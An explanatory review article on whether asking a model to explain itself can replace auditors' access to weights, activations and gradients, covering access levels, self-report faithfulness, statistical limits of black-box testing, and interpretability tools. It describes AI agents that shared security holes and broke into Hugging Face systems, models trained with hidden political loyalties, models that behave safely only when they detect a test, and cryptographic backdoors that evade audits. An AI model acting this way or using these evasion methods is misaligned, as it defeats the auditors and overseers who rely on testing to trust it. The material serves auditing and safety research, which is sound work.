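# Can Asking a Model to Explain Itself Replace an Auditor's Access to Its Weights?

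## What can an auditor be given, and what counts as a model explaining itself?

An AI auditor examines an AI system to support or refute a claim about it, such as that a chatbot will refuse to help build a weapon or that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Developers audit their own systems, and outsiders audit them too, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, journalists and academics. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish external auditors, whom the developer hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. This difference affects auditors' independence more than their methods, so "external auditor" covers both here.

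Auditors mostly examine large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text and produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. External auditors can usually send text and read the replies, but they cannot see the computation in between. They can also ask the model why it did something, what it tends to do, or what its goals are. To judge whether its answers could replace access to the computation, it helps to know what that access would offer.

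### What is inside a model

A network with two inputs, a and b, that computes output = 2a − b has the weights 2 and −1. Training fixed these weights, and they stay the same whatever the input.

If a = 3 and b = 1, the network multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, multiplies 1 by −1 to get −1, and adds the results to get 5. The 6 and the −1 are activations, intermediate numbers that exist only while the network processes this input. If a were 4, the first activation would be 8.

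A gradient lists how fast the output would change if each of a set of numbers changed slightly. For a model that multiplies input a by the weight 2 and input b by the weight −1 and adds the results, the output is 5 when a is 3 and b is 1. Raising a to 3.1 lifts the output to 5.2, twice the change in a, and raising b to 1.1 lowers it to 4.9, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (2, −1). Raising the weight 2 to 2.1 gives an output of 5.3, and raising the weight −1 to −0.9 gives 5.1, so the gradient with respect to the weights is (3, 1). Training uses this second gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that improves the output. Fine-tuning continues this training on a finished model, usually with a small set of examples.

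A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the 5 is the score for "yes" and a similar sum gives "no" a score of 3. The usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives "yes" about 88% and "no" about 12%. A user sees only the word "yes", but an auditor who sees the 88% knows that the answer could have been "no", and can track how the probability changes as the question is reworded, well before the answer flips.

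An auditor hardly needs access to the weights of a network this small, because two queries reveal them: a = 1, b = 0 returns 2, and a = 0, b = 1 returns −1. But this works only because the auditor already knows that the network is a plain weighted sum. Suppose the developer had added an extra term, 100 × max(0, a − 1000), which is zero unless a exceeds 1000. Every test with a at or below 1000 would return the same output as before, and the gradient at a = 3 would still be (2, −1). To find the extra term, an auditor would have to test a value of a above 1000 or read the weights. A real model's weights are much harder to read than this formula because there are billions of them in many layers, and auditors need further tools to interpret them.

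### Levels of access

The most useful vocabulary for all this comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish five forms of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations.
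- De facto white-box access: the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for instance through an interface to the developer's machines, but cannot copy the weights.
- White-box access: the auditor has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

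Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels, so a developer can grant it with any of them or on its own.

The table condenses Casper and colleagues' list of techniques for each form. An "attack" here is an input, or a change to the activations, designed to make the model fail.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
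| Test sets and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated attacks that need no gradients, or that come from another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients or made on the activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpreting internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
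| Reviewing training data, methods and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The grey-box column shows one common case, in which the auditor sees token probabilities. Other forms of grey-box access would permit other things. The two white-box columns differ only in the last row, so a developer who fears theft can in principle permit every analysis without letting the weights leave its premises.

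Other papers define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigating incidents after the fact, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but cannot see model internals. The typical example is a company that deploys somebody else's model. Two "grey-box audits" may therefore involve very different access, so a reader should look for the list of what the auditor saw.

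### What a model can report about itself

A self-report is anything a model says about its own behaviour, reasoning, internal state or aims when someone asks. These are different subjects, and evidence that a model reports accurately on one is not evidence that it reports accurately on the others.

A model can explain a single answer. When asked why it rejected a job applicant, for example, it may reply that the applicant had too little experience. The explanation is faithful if the lack of experience caused the rejection. An auditor can check this by changing only the years of experience and seeing whether the decision changes. For the small network above, "the output is 5 mainly because a is large" would be a faithful explanation, since a contributes 6 and b contributes −1.

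A model can also describe a general tendency, such as whether it favours applicants from famous universities. Such a description covers many inputs, and the natural test is how well it predicts what the model then does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored models' self-descriptions this way and found that each model's answers fit other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. A description can therefore be roughly right because the model has learned how AI assistants generally behave, without containing anything specific to the model under audit.

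A model can also report on a current internal state, such as how certain it is or which concept is active in it. Such a report is introspection in the strict sense only if it is accurate because the internal state caused it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. The statement must be about the machine that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. A correct guess fails the second condition. As an example of a test for dependence, Šekrst cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, who inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model's report changed to match. This experiment required access to the activations.

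Finally, a model can admit a hidden aim, which is a goal it pursues without disclosing it. The aim itself may give the model a reason to conceal it. Reports about hidden aims are also hard to score, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore train test models to have a known hidden behaviour and check whether questioning reveals it.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the field differently in *Position*, a paper on training models to be consistent with their own self-descriptions. They ask what the description is about (internal mechanisms, behaviours, uncertainty or weights) and whether it concerns a single contrast or a general property. These distinctions matter a good deal to auditors. An auditor can check "I would refuse this request but not that one" with two queries, but needs access to the internals to check "This internal feature responds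 to a certain class of inputs."

### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles a self-report, but the model writes it without being asked about itself, and the answer may depend on it. A model that multiplies 47 by 83 might write that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 3 = 141, and then answer 3,901. If it relied on those lines, changing one of them would change the answer. If someone asks afterwards how the model got 3,901, its reply is a self-report and plays no part in producing the number.

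*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that the chain of thought appeals to overseers because models use it to compute step by step, which exposes some of their reasoning before they act. How much it exposes varies. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes chains that the model needs to reach its answer from chains that rationalise an answer it had already reached, and reports monitoring failures with both.

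The chain can also contain admissions that the visible answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when models were given misleading hints, a monitor reading only the visible answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. An auditor who has the chain of thought therefore has different evidence from one who has only the answers, and the developer decides whether to provide it. Charnock and colleagues list the chain of thought under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box.

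### What the audit has to show

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is claiming. The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists. One input that reliably makes the model give instructions for a poison is enough to prove it, whether the auditor found that input by luck, by using gradients, or by asking the model about its weaknesses.

Showing that a failure is absent or rare is far harder. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, because the untested inputs always outnumber the tested ones. An auditor who calls a failure "rare" must say which inputs that claim covers, since a failure that almost never occurs in ordinary conversation may be easy for an attacker to trigger.

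Casper and colleagues illustrate what access to internals could add with the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. An auditor who only queries the model can collect any number of conversations in which it does not pander. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor trained classifiers on the model's activations and none could predict whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, because a model that does not represent the user's politics cannot pander to them. However, the classifiers may fail only because the auditor used the wrong kind, and Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect.

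An auditor may also need to show what caused a failure. A court or a regulator may want to know whether a hiring tool rejected someone because of age, and a developer needs to know what to repair. A black-box auditor can vary the inputs and see which ones affect the output. The auditor needs white-box tools to trace the effect to a component inside the model, and outside-the-box access to trace it to its origin in training. For example, querying the model cannot show that the people who rated its answers during training were unrepresentative.

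### Why asking is attractive

Weights embody most of what a developer has spent on a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues list them among the assets that the law or professional norms often protect, through trade-secret rules and in some cases export controls. Charnock and colleagues note that even partial access can leak information, since an outsider can work out details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone. They add that setting up safeguards takes time that staff may not have. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is also making companies more restrictive about their data and architectures, which makes black-box methods more desirable.

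Deep audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. The most demanding kind, with continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. These sums cover whole engagements, not just access, but they give a rough idea of how much a cheap substitute might save.

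Cen and Alur argue for black-box testing. Black-box tests do not expose the developer's secrets, and they need fewer resources. An auditor can also reuse them after the developer changes the training process, because they do not depend on how the model works. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have, but they acknowledge that it is not always enough.

Asking the model has these same advantages, and it seems to offer some of what white-box access does, namely the model's reasons and aims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that anyone can get a self-explanation by typing a follow-up question into an ordinary chat window. Šekrst warns that because self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and cite, people will tend to rely on them more than they should.

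### When asking could replace access

Substitution makes sense only relative to a claim. For a given claim, asking the model can replace access to its weights only if:

- the answers are about as accurate as the analysis that access would allow;
- an auditor can catch errors in the answers without having the weights;
- the answers hold up when the model or its developer has a reason to mislead.

The accuracy of a model's explanations should be compared with what white-box tools deliver in practice, which may be less than one would hope. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark built from test models, some of which were trained to explain their decision rule faithfully. On those models, prompting and reading the answers did at least as well as every white-box method tested. An auditor who could rely on such explanations would have little use for the weights when predicting the model's decisions, but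 it is hard to know when explanations are faithful.

An auditor must be able to catch errors in a model's explanations. Some of the checks that Barez and colleagues recommend need only queries. The auditor can rephrase the question to see whether the explanation stays the same, or change the input that the model named to see whether the output changes accordingly. Other checks require access to the model's internals, such as switching off an internal feature that the model claims to have used. How well an auditor can check a report therefore depends on what it claims. If a model reports that it writes worse code for users in one particular city, an auditor can test this in an afternoon. If it reports that it has no hidden preferences, there is nothing specific to test, and a model that has learned a stock denial will repeat it however the question is phrased. Barez and colleagues hold that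 self-report alone cannot establish the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives.

*Pando* also includes models trained to give confident explanations of the wrong rule, and these explanations look just like honest ones. The motive to mislead may be the developers' rather than the model's, because developers choose the examples from which a model learns to talk about itself. Šekrst traced the origin of the familiar denial that begins "As an AI language model" in small open models whose training data are public. The denial was almost absent from the trillions of tokens in the first stage of training and came from about 0.65 billion tokens of curated dialogue that the developers added later. Other dialogues could have taught the model to make a different statement about itself, true or false.

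## What can an auditor establish by querying a model?

Cen and Alur argue for black-box access by comparing it with the alternatives. A developer could instead show an auditor the training data, the training procedure or the architecture, and each of these can expose problems. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed ranking formula gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a like, which amplified emotional content. An early audit of that formula might have pushed the company to justify it. But the same data and procedure can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor has to test the finished model to know how it behaves.

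Queries also let an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, before the product reaches anyone. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum because of its other advantages, which are secrecy, low cost and reusability. Diakopoulos (2026) agrees in *Auditing AI Behavior* and adds that any further access should match the scope of the audit. For instance, an auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning would remove a model's safeguards benefits from having the weights.

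A model may recognise a test and behave differently, so black-box results may not show how it behaves in practice. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", in contrast to audits of human recruiters, who can hide their preferences. The auditor may also be querying a different model from the one the service claims to provide. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies gateways, services that pass requests on to a model, and how many queries an auditor needs to detect a swap when a trusted copy is available for comparison. If the gateway swaps the model for every request, the auditor's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of queries. If it diverts only a fraction ε of requests, the number needed grows with 1/ε when the substitute's replies are easy to recognise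 and with 1/ε² when they are not. For a gateway that diverts one request in 100, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

### What a bad output proves

A single harmful reply proves that a failure exists, but it does not show how often the failure occurs, or why.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) show how easily an auditor can mistake the reason for a model's bad outputs. They trained versions of Qwen, an open-weight language model, to encourage users towards extreme acts such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. In one test, an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition elicited the behaviour in 40% of 20 audits of the smallest trained model. The same model without this training produced loyal-looking replies in 70%. Both models did produce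 bad outputs, but only the comparison between them showed that these outputs were not evidence of a planted loyalty.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which bad outputs and their absence also count differently. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with a rule, the evidence can overturn that presumption but cannot confirm it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring tools but doesn't specify the presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, no amount of data will make the result significant. Employers also gain under this presumption by releasing as little data as possible. A law could instead presume noncompliance and require the provider to supply enough evidence to show compliance. The auditor would then need to know how many clean results are enough.

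### What an absence of bad outputs proves

If an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen queries and sees no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is lower. For n queries without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 (one over 5%) is very nearly 3. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses the same relation to calculate how many queries an auditor needs to catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries. A 95% chance of catching it requires 2,996 queries, and a 99% chance requires 4,606.

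These limits are loose given how many queries people send to AI models. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but at 100 million queries a day it would occur about 100 times daily. An auditor would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and queries to deployed models at billions a day.

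Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks rather than answer single questions, often use far fewer runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which another model put Beam through 16 scenarios, twenty times each, to see whether Beam would weaken controls over itself. Beam never did so in the scenarios about resisting shutdown or subverting oversight. By the same arithmetic, twenty runs of one scenario without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% in that scenario. Eighty such runs across four of these scenarios are compatible with a rate of up to about 4%.

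All these figures hold only for the kind of query that the auditor sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on roads where it rarely snows. A customer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, but the tests barely covered those conditions. More tests on the same roads would tighten the bound for those roads but provide very little evidence of how the car would perform for that customer.

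Jones and colleagues developed a method that an auditor could use to forecast harmful replies even if a test produced none. A model's replies are partly random, so a query that it refused may get a harmful answer on another try. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test query and track how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. In their data, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives −3.1 for 10,000 queries and −2.0 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

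Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and attackers who adapt will violate that assumption. It also works best when the auditor can read the probabilities of particular outputs directly, as in most of the experiments, which requires more than black-box access. An auditor who sees only text must send each query a hundred times or more to estimate those probabilities. In a smaller trial that estimated them this way, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

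### How far better questions help

Since nobody can test every input, auditors use rules of thumb to choose which ones to test. Casper and colleagues object that this misses failures that typical test sets do not trigger. Since their paper appeared, auditors have begun using other models to do much of the search for failures. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a widely used tool for this. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the tools that the model under test tries to use, and converses with it over many turns. Another model then scores the transcript. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an example of the instructions. To test whether a model gives in to disguised harmful requests, the researchers tell the auditor model to invent a new disguise, such as a role-play or a false claim of authority, rather than reuse a known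 template.

This kind of search can find complicated failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, split the incident into four steps:

- writing files to shared infrastructure
- asking other agents for help
- sharing security holes with other agents
- using those holes to reach outside systems

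Given only a general description of each behaviour, an automated auditor elicited all four from a publicly available model. The effort varied greatly between behaviours, and requests for help were so rare that finding them took most of the computation used in the whole exercise. Adding another model to review earlier attempts and suggest new ideas reduced the computation needed for an 80% chance of eliciting such requests by a factor of 2.2.

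Automated auditors thus make a large input space more manageable, but finding a behaviour takes more work the rarer it is. They must also invent realistic settings, and contrived details can reveal that the situation is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore has the model under test continue transcripts of real coding sessions. *ANCHOR* points out that auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

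Someone also has to decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues argue that the auditor's choice of inputs biases black-box results, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Automation only partly removes this problem. Slocum and colleagues note that standard tests did not cover most of the behaviours behind the Hugging Face incident, and that their hand-built reproduction succeeded only because they already knew what to look for.

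Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. Their trained models showed the hidden loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They tried to draw it out with five kinds of fixed prompt, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the first words of its answer for it. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would activate it but not which politician it favoured. Once they knew the politician, direct questioning revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies from the three main models. Petri did no better at the lower levels of knowledge, where its scores for trained and untrained models were hard to tell apart.

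Each zero comes from only 30 replies, so the true rate could be nearly 10%, but the zeros recur for every combination of technique and model. They show that a clean result depends heavily on what the auditor thought to ask. Black-box tools can still find hidden behaviour, and they did well on AuditBench, another collection of test models. Checking the training data worked better here. A model that rated samples of the data for concerning content picked out planted examples even when they made up a small share of it, though less precisely as that share fell.

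Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if another company will run the model without the filter or if a thief copies the weights, but not for claims about the product as a whole, since users interact with the model and the filter together. A developer could solve much of this problem by letting the auditor query the model with the filter switched off, which requires no access to the weights.

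Their last relevant objection is that queries give little help in finding causes. Methods that explain a decision by varying the input often fail to identify what really caused it, and a developer who only knows the bad outputs can do little except train against them, which may leave the underlying flaw in place. Some audits, however, do not need to find a cause. Local Law 144 concerns the rates at which a hiring tool selects people from different groups, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access to measure those rates, provided the auditor knows the population of applicants. They concede that such access is not enough in cases that depend on intent, which much of American law considers in deciding who is at fault, because querying a model cannot reveal what its developers intended.

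### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Everything so far leaves open the hope that a clever enough auditor with a large enough budget would find any failure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this hope fails against a malicious developer. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor as follows:

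1. It trains an honest classifier.
2. It creates two keys for a digital signature scheme, the technique that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The secret key produces a signature for any message, and the public key checks whether a signature is valid.
3. It adds a routine that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise it does nothing.
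4. To get a customer's loan approved, it computes the right signature and hides it in details that nobody examines, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

The altered classifier differs from the honest one only on applications that carry a valid signature. To find a difference, an auditor without the secret key would have to forge a signature. Any efficient method of finding the backdoor through queries would therefore also be an efficient method of forging signatures. If signatures were 256 bits long and only one were valid for each message, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^77 attempts. Seeing some applications that use the backdoor would not help the auditor construct another.

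The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The proof also assumes that the auditor can run only computations of feasible length, since someone with unlimited time could try every signature. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds for a classifier trained by any method. However, it concerns deliberate sabotage, since nothing in ordinary training would place an accidental failure behind a signature check.

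With this construction, even an auditor who has the weights cannot work out an input that sets off the backdoor. The auditor might notice the routine that checks signatures, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise it. They prove a stronger result for a much narrower class of models. These are networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and leaves fixed, training only the output layer. A dishonest developer can draw the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern, and can then flip the classifier's decision by adding that pattern to an input. An auditor with all the weights and all the training data cannot feasibly distinguish this network from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar proof for another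 kind of single-layer network assumes that a different statistical problem is hard.

The stronger theorem does not apply to large language models, because they have many layers and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their work removes any general guarantee that an auditor with the weights will find a backdoor, but it does not show that access to a language model's weights is useless for finding one.

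They also suggest defences that do not depend on detection. The user of a classifier can average its decisions over many slightly altered copies of each input, which disables any backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the alterations. This needs only queries, but the user must know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. Another defence is to make the developer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. For the single-layer networks, that proof would have to cover the source of the random numbers, because that is all a dishonest developer tampers with.

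### Recent proofs about black-box evaluation

Three papers from 2026 prove limits on querying, not all of which rely on cryptography. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* considers a model with a list of possible triggers, at most one of which changes its behaviour. The auditor sees random samples of the model's behaviour and can choose each query based on earlier results. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the number of possible triggers, and it grows further if the trigger changes the behaviour only slightly. The theorem assumes that the auditor has no reason to suspect one trigger more than another. A good hint shortens the list, which is consistent with what happened when Lamerton and Roger told their auditors the politician's name.

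Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, deals with models that respond to signs of being tested. The paper illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails line the safe route, but half of the layouts in actual use have none. An agent that follows the safe route when it detects guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when it does not will pass every test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

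- The auditor observes a finite set of interactions.
- Models can act on cues that accompany testing.
- Two models exist that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

No behavioural test of this kind can therefore tell the two models apart. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's practical importance depends on whether such models occur. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled a test and to diverge when it did not. This proves that such models can exist but does not show how common they are. The paper also proves that the less the available cues reveal about whether a test is under way, the less a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. Auditors can therefore gain something by making tests more realistic.

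Srivastava calculates how far an auditor can misjudge risk when test queries differ from those in actual use. Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one give identical replies except on certain trigger inputs, where the unsafe model always fails. If triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test queries but 1 in 10 queries in actual use, the unsafe model will fail 10% of the time in use and the safe one never will. After 10,000 random test queries, there is a 90% chance that the auditor has seen no trigger and so has no evidence of which model they are testing. However the auditor estimates the failure rate in use, the average error will be at least 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the two models.

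Srivastava proves that choosing queries cleverly does not help an auditor when a model's triggers are scattered so randomly that every query has the same small chance of hitting one. But such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the theorem guarantees only a tiny error. To get triggers that are common in use and impossible to find in tests, Srivastava uses cryptography, assuming that whoever supplies the real inputs holds a secret for making triggers and that the auditor cannot compute the function the model uses to recognise them. The second assumption is stronger than Goldwasser and colleagues need, since their backdoor stays hidden from queries even if the auditor has the public key. Srivastava stresses that all these results concern worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

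The same paper argues that access to a model's internals overcomes these barriers. It assumes the auditor has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and detects the dangerous state better than chance. Even if the probe is perfect, the paper's formula requires about 39,500 inputs from actual use to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But a black-box auditor with inputs from actual use would not face the barrier either, because they could submit those inputs to the model and count the failures. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 inputs would be enough. In this theorem, the advantage over black-box testing therefore comes from knowing what real users send rather than from the probe.

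## What do activations, gradients and fine-tuning add?

Srivastava's theorem assumes the auditor already has a working probe. In practice, an auditor with white-box access gets billions of numbers and has to build tools to interpret them. The main tools are gradient-guided search, probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and fine-tuning. They differ in the access they need and in the claims they can support.

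### Searching for failures with gradients

To prove that a failure exists, an auditor has to find an input that triggers it. Gradients help because they show which small changes to an input would bring the model closer to failing.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. Suppose the list for one token has 4,096 numbers, and the auditor wants to know how the probability of a harmful answer depends on each one. Without gradients, the auditor could find out with 4,097 runs of the model, one on the original input and one for each number with only that number raised slightly.

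Computing the gradient of the output with respect to every input takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass computes the output and stores the activations. The backward pass works from the output back to the input, reusing at each layer what it has already computed for the layers after it. Suppose the model first computes u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ and then outputs 3u. The backward pass calculates once that the output changes three times as fast as u, then multiplies each weight by 3 to get all 4,096 entries of the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole gradient takes about as much as three forward passes.

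Casper and colleagues describe many black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient versions of this, because these attacks estimate gradients from many queries. A user of an ordinary chatbot could not even carry out the 4,097 runs, since a text box gives them no way to slightly raise one of the internal numbers.

Gradient search is harder for text than for images because tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can. Auditors therefore use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens are most promising, test those, and repeat. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that people and black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. Black-box methods tend to find natural-sounding inputs, which matter more if the concern is what ordinary users will type.

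An auditor can get some of this benefit without the audited model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that gradient searches on an open model produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models. But if an attack found this way fails on the closed model, the auditor learns little about what a gradient search on that model would have found.

A gradient search that finds no failure is better evidence of safety than the same number of random queries, because it looks for the worst case. But the search works only if the gradient leads towards the failure. In the small network with the extra term 100 × max(0, a − 1000), an auditor who followed the gradient towards higher outputs would keep raising a, pass 1,000 and discover the term. The signature check in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor provides no such gradient, because a nearly correct signature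 has no more effect than a random one.

Auditors can also look for failures by changing a model's activations instead of its input. Casper and colleagues favour these "latent space" attacks for failures that are hard to find from the input, such as backdoors and deception, because activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does. The attacks also avoid the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. If no change within a given size makes the model fail, no input that changes the activations by that much or less can make it fail either. But the search may find activations that no text would produce, so some of the failures it finds may never occur in use.

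### Probes and the argument from absence

A linear probe classifies a model's activations by computing

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the probe's own weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and σ converts any number into a probability. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the concept is present.

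To train the probe, the auditor runs the model on inputs with and without the concept, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. The auditor needs activations from the chosen layer but not the model's weights, so a developer could allow probing as a form of grey-box access.

Casper and colleagues' example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics relies on such classifiers. If the activations carried no information about a user's politics, the model could not pander, even in conversations that nobody has tested.

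The argument is valid, but an auditor can only observe that a particular probe failed. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for conservative users and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for liberal users. No linear probe can classify more than three of these four cases correctly. Yet the information is fully present, because the product of the two activations is 1 for every conservative and −1 for every liberal. A later layer could compute an equivalent of that product and use it.

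The auditor may also have looked in the wrong place. If a user writes "I'm a conservative", the activations for that word in the first layer encode the word itself, so a probe there will almost certainly succeed. The auditor needs to know whether the information reaches the part of the computation that produces the answer. Language models can draw on the activations of earlier words at many layers, so an auditor would have to check many layers and positions before calling the information absent.

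A failed probe is more informative if the auditor shows that the same kind of probe works on a model that does encode the information. For example, the auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model to pander to users' politics and train a probe on that copy. If the probe detects users' politics in the copy but not in the original, the failure is less likely to be the probe's fault. That is evidence that the original doesn't encode users' politics, but not proof, since it might encode them in a different way.

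A probe can also succeed on a model that does not pander, because models represent a great deal that they may never use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recovered traits such as a user's gender or occupation from activations when the context implied them. An auditor can better test whether the user's politics affects the answers by changing "conservative" to "liberal" in the prompt and comparing the replies, which needs only black-box access.

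### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that the auditor already has in mind. This is a serious restriction, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a secret loyalty until they knew which politician it favoured. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being given a list. It approximates each set of activations as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training finds directions that reconstruct the activations well while keeping most of the strengths at zero. If h = (3, 4) and one of the directions is (0.6, 0.8), then a single feature with strength 5 accounts for h exactly. The auditor then looks at the texts on which this feature is strongest and tries to work out what they have in common.

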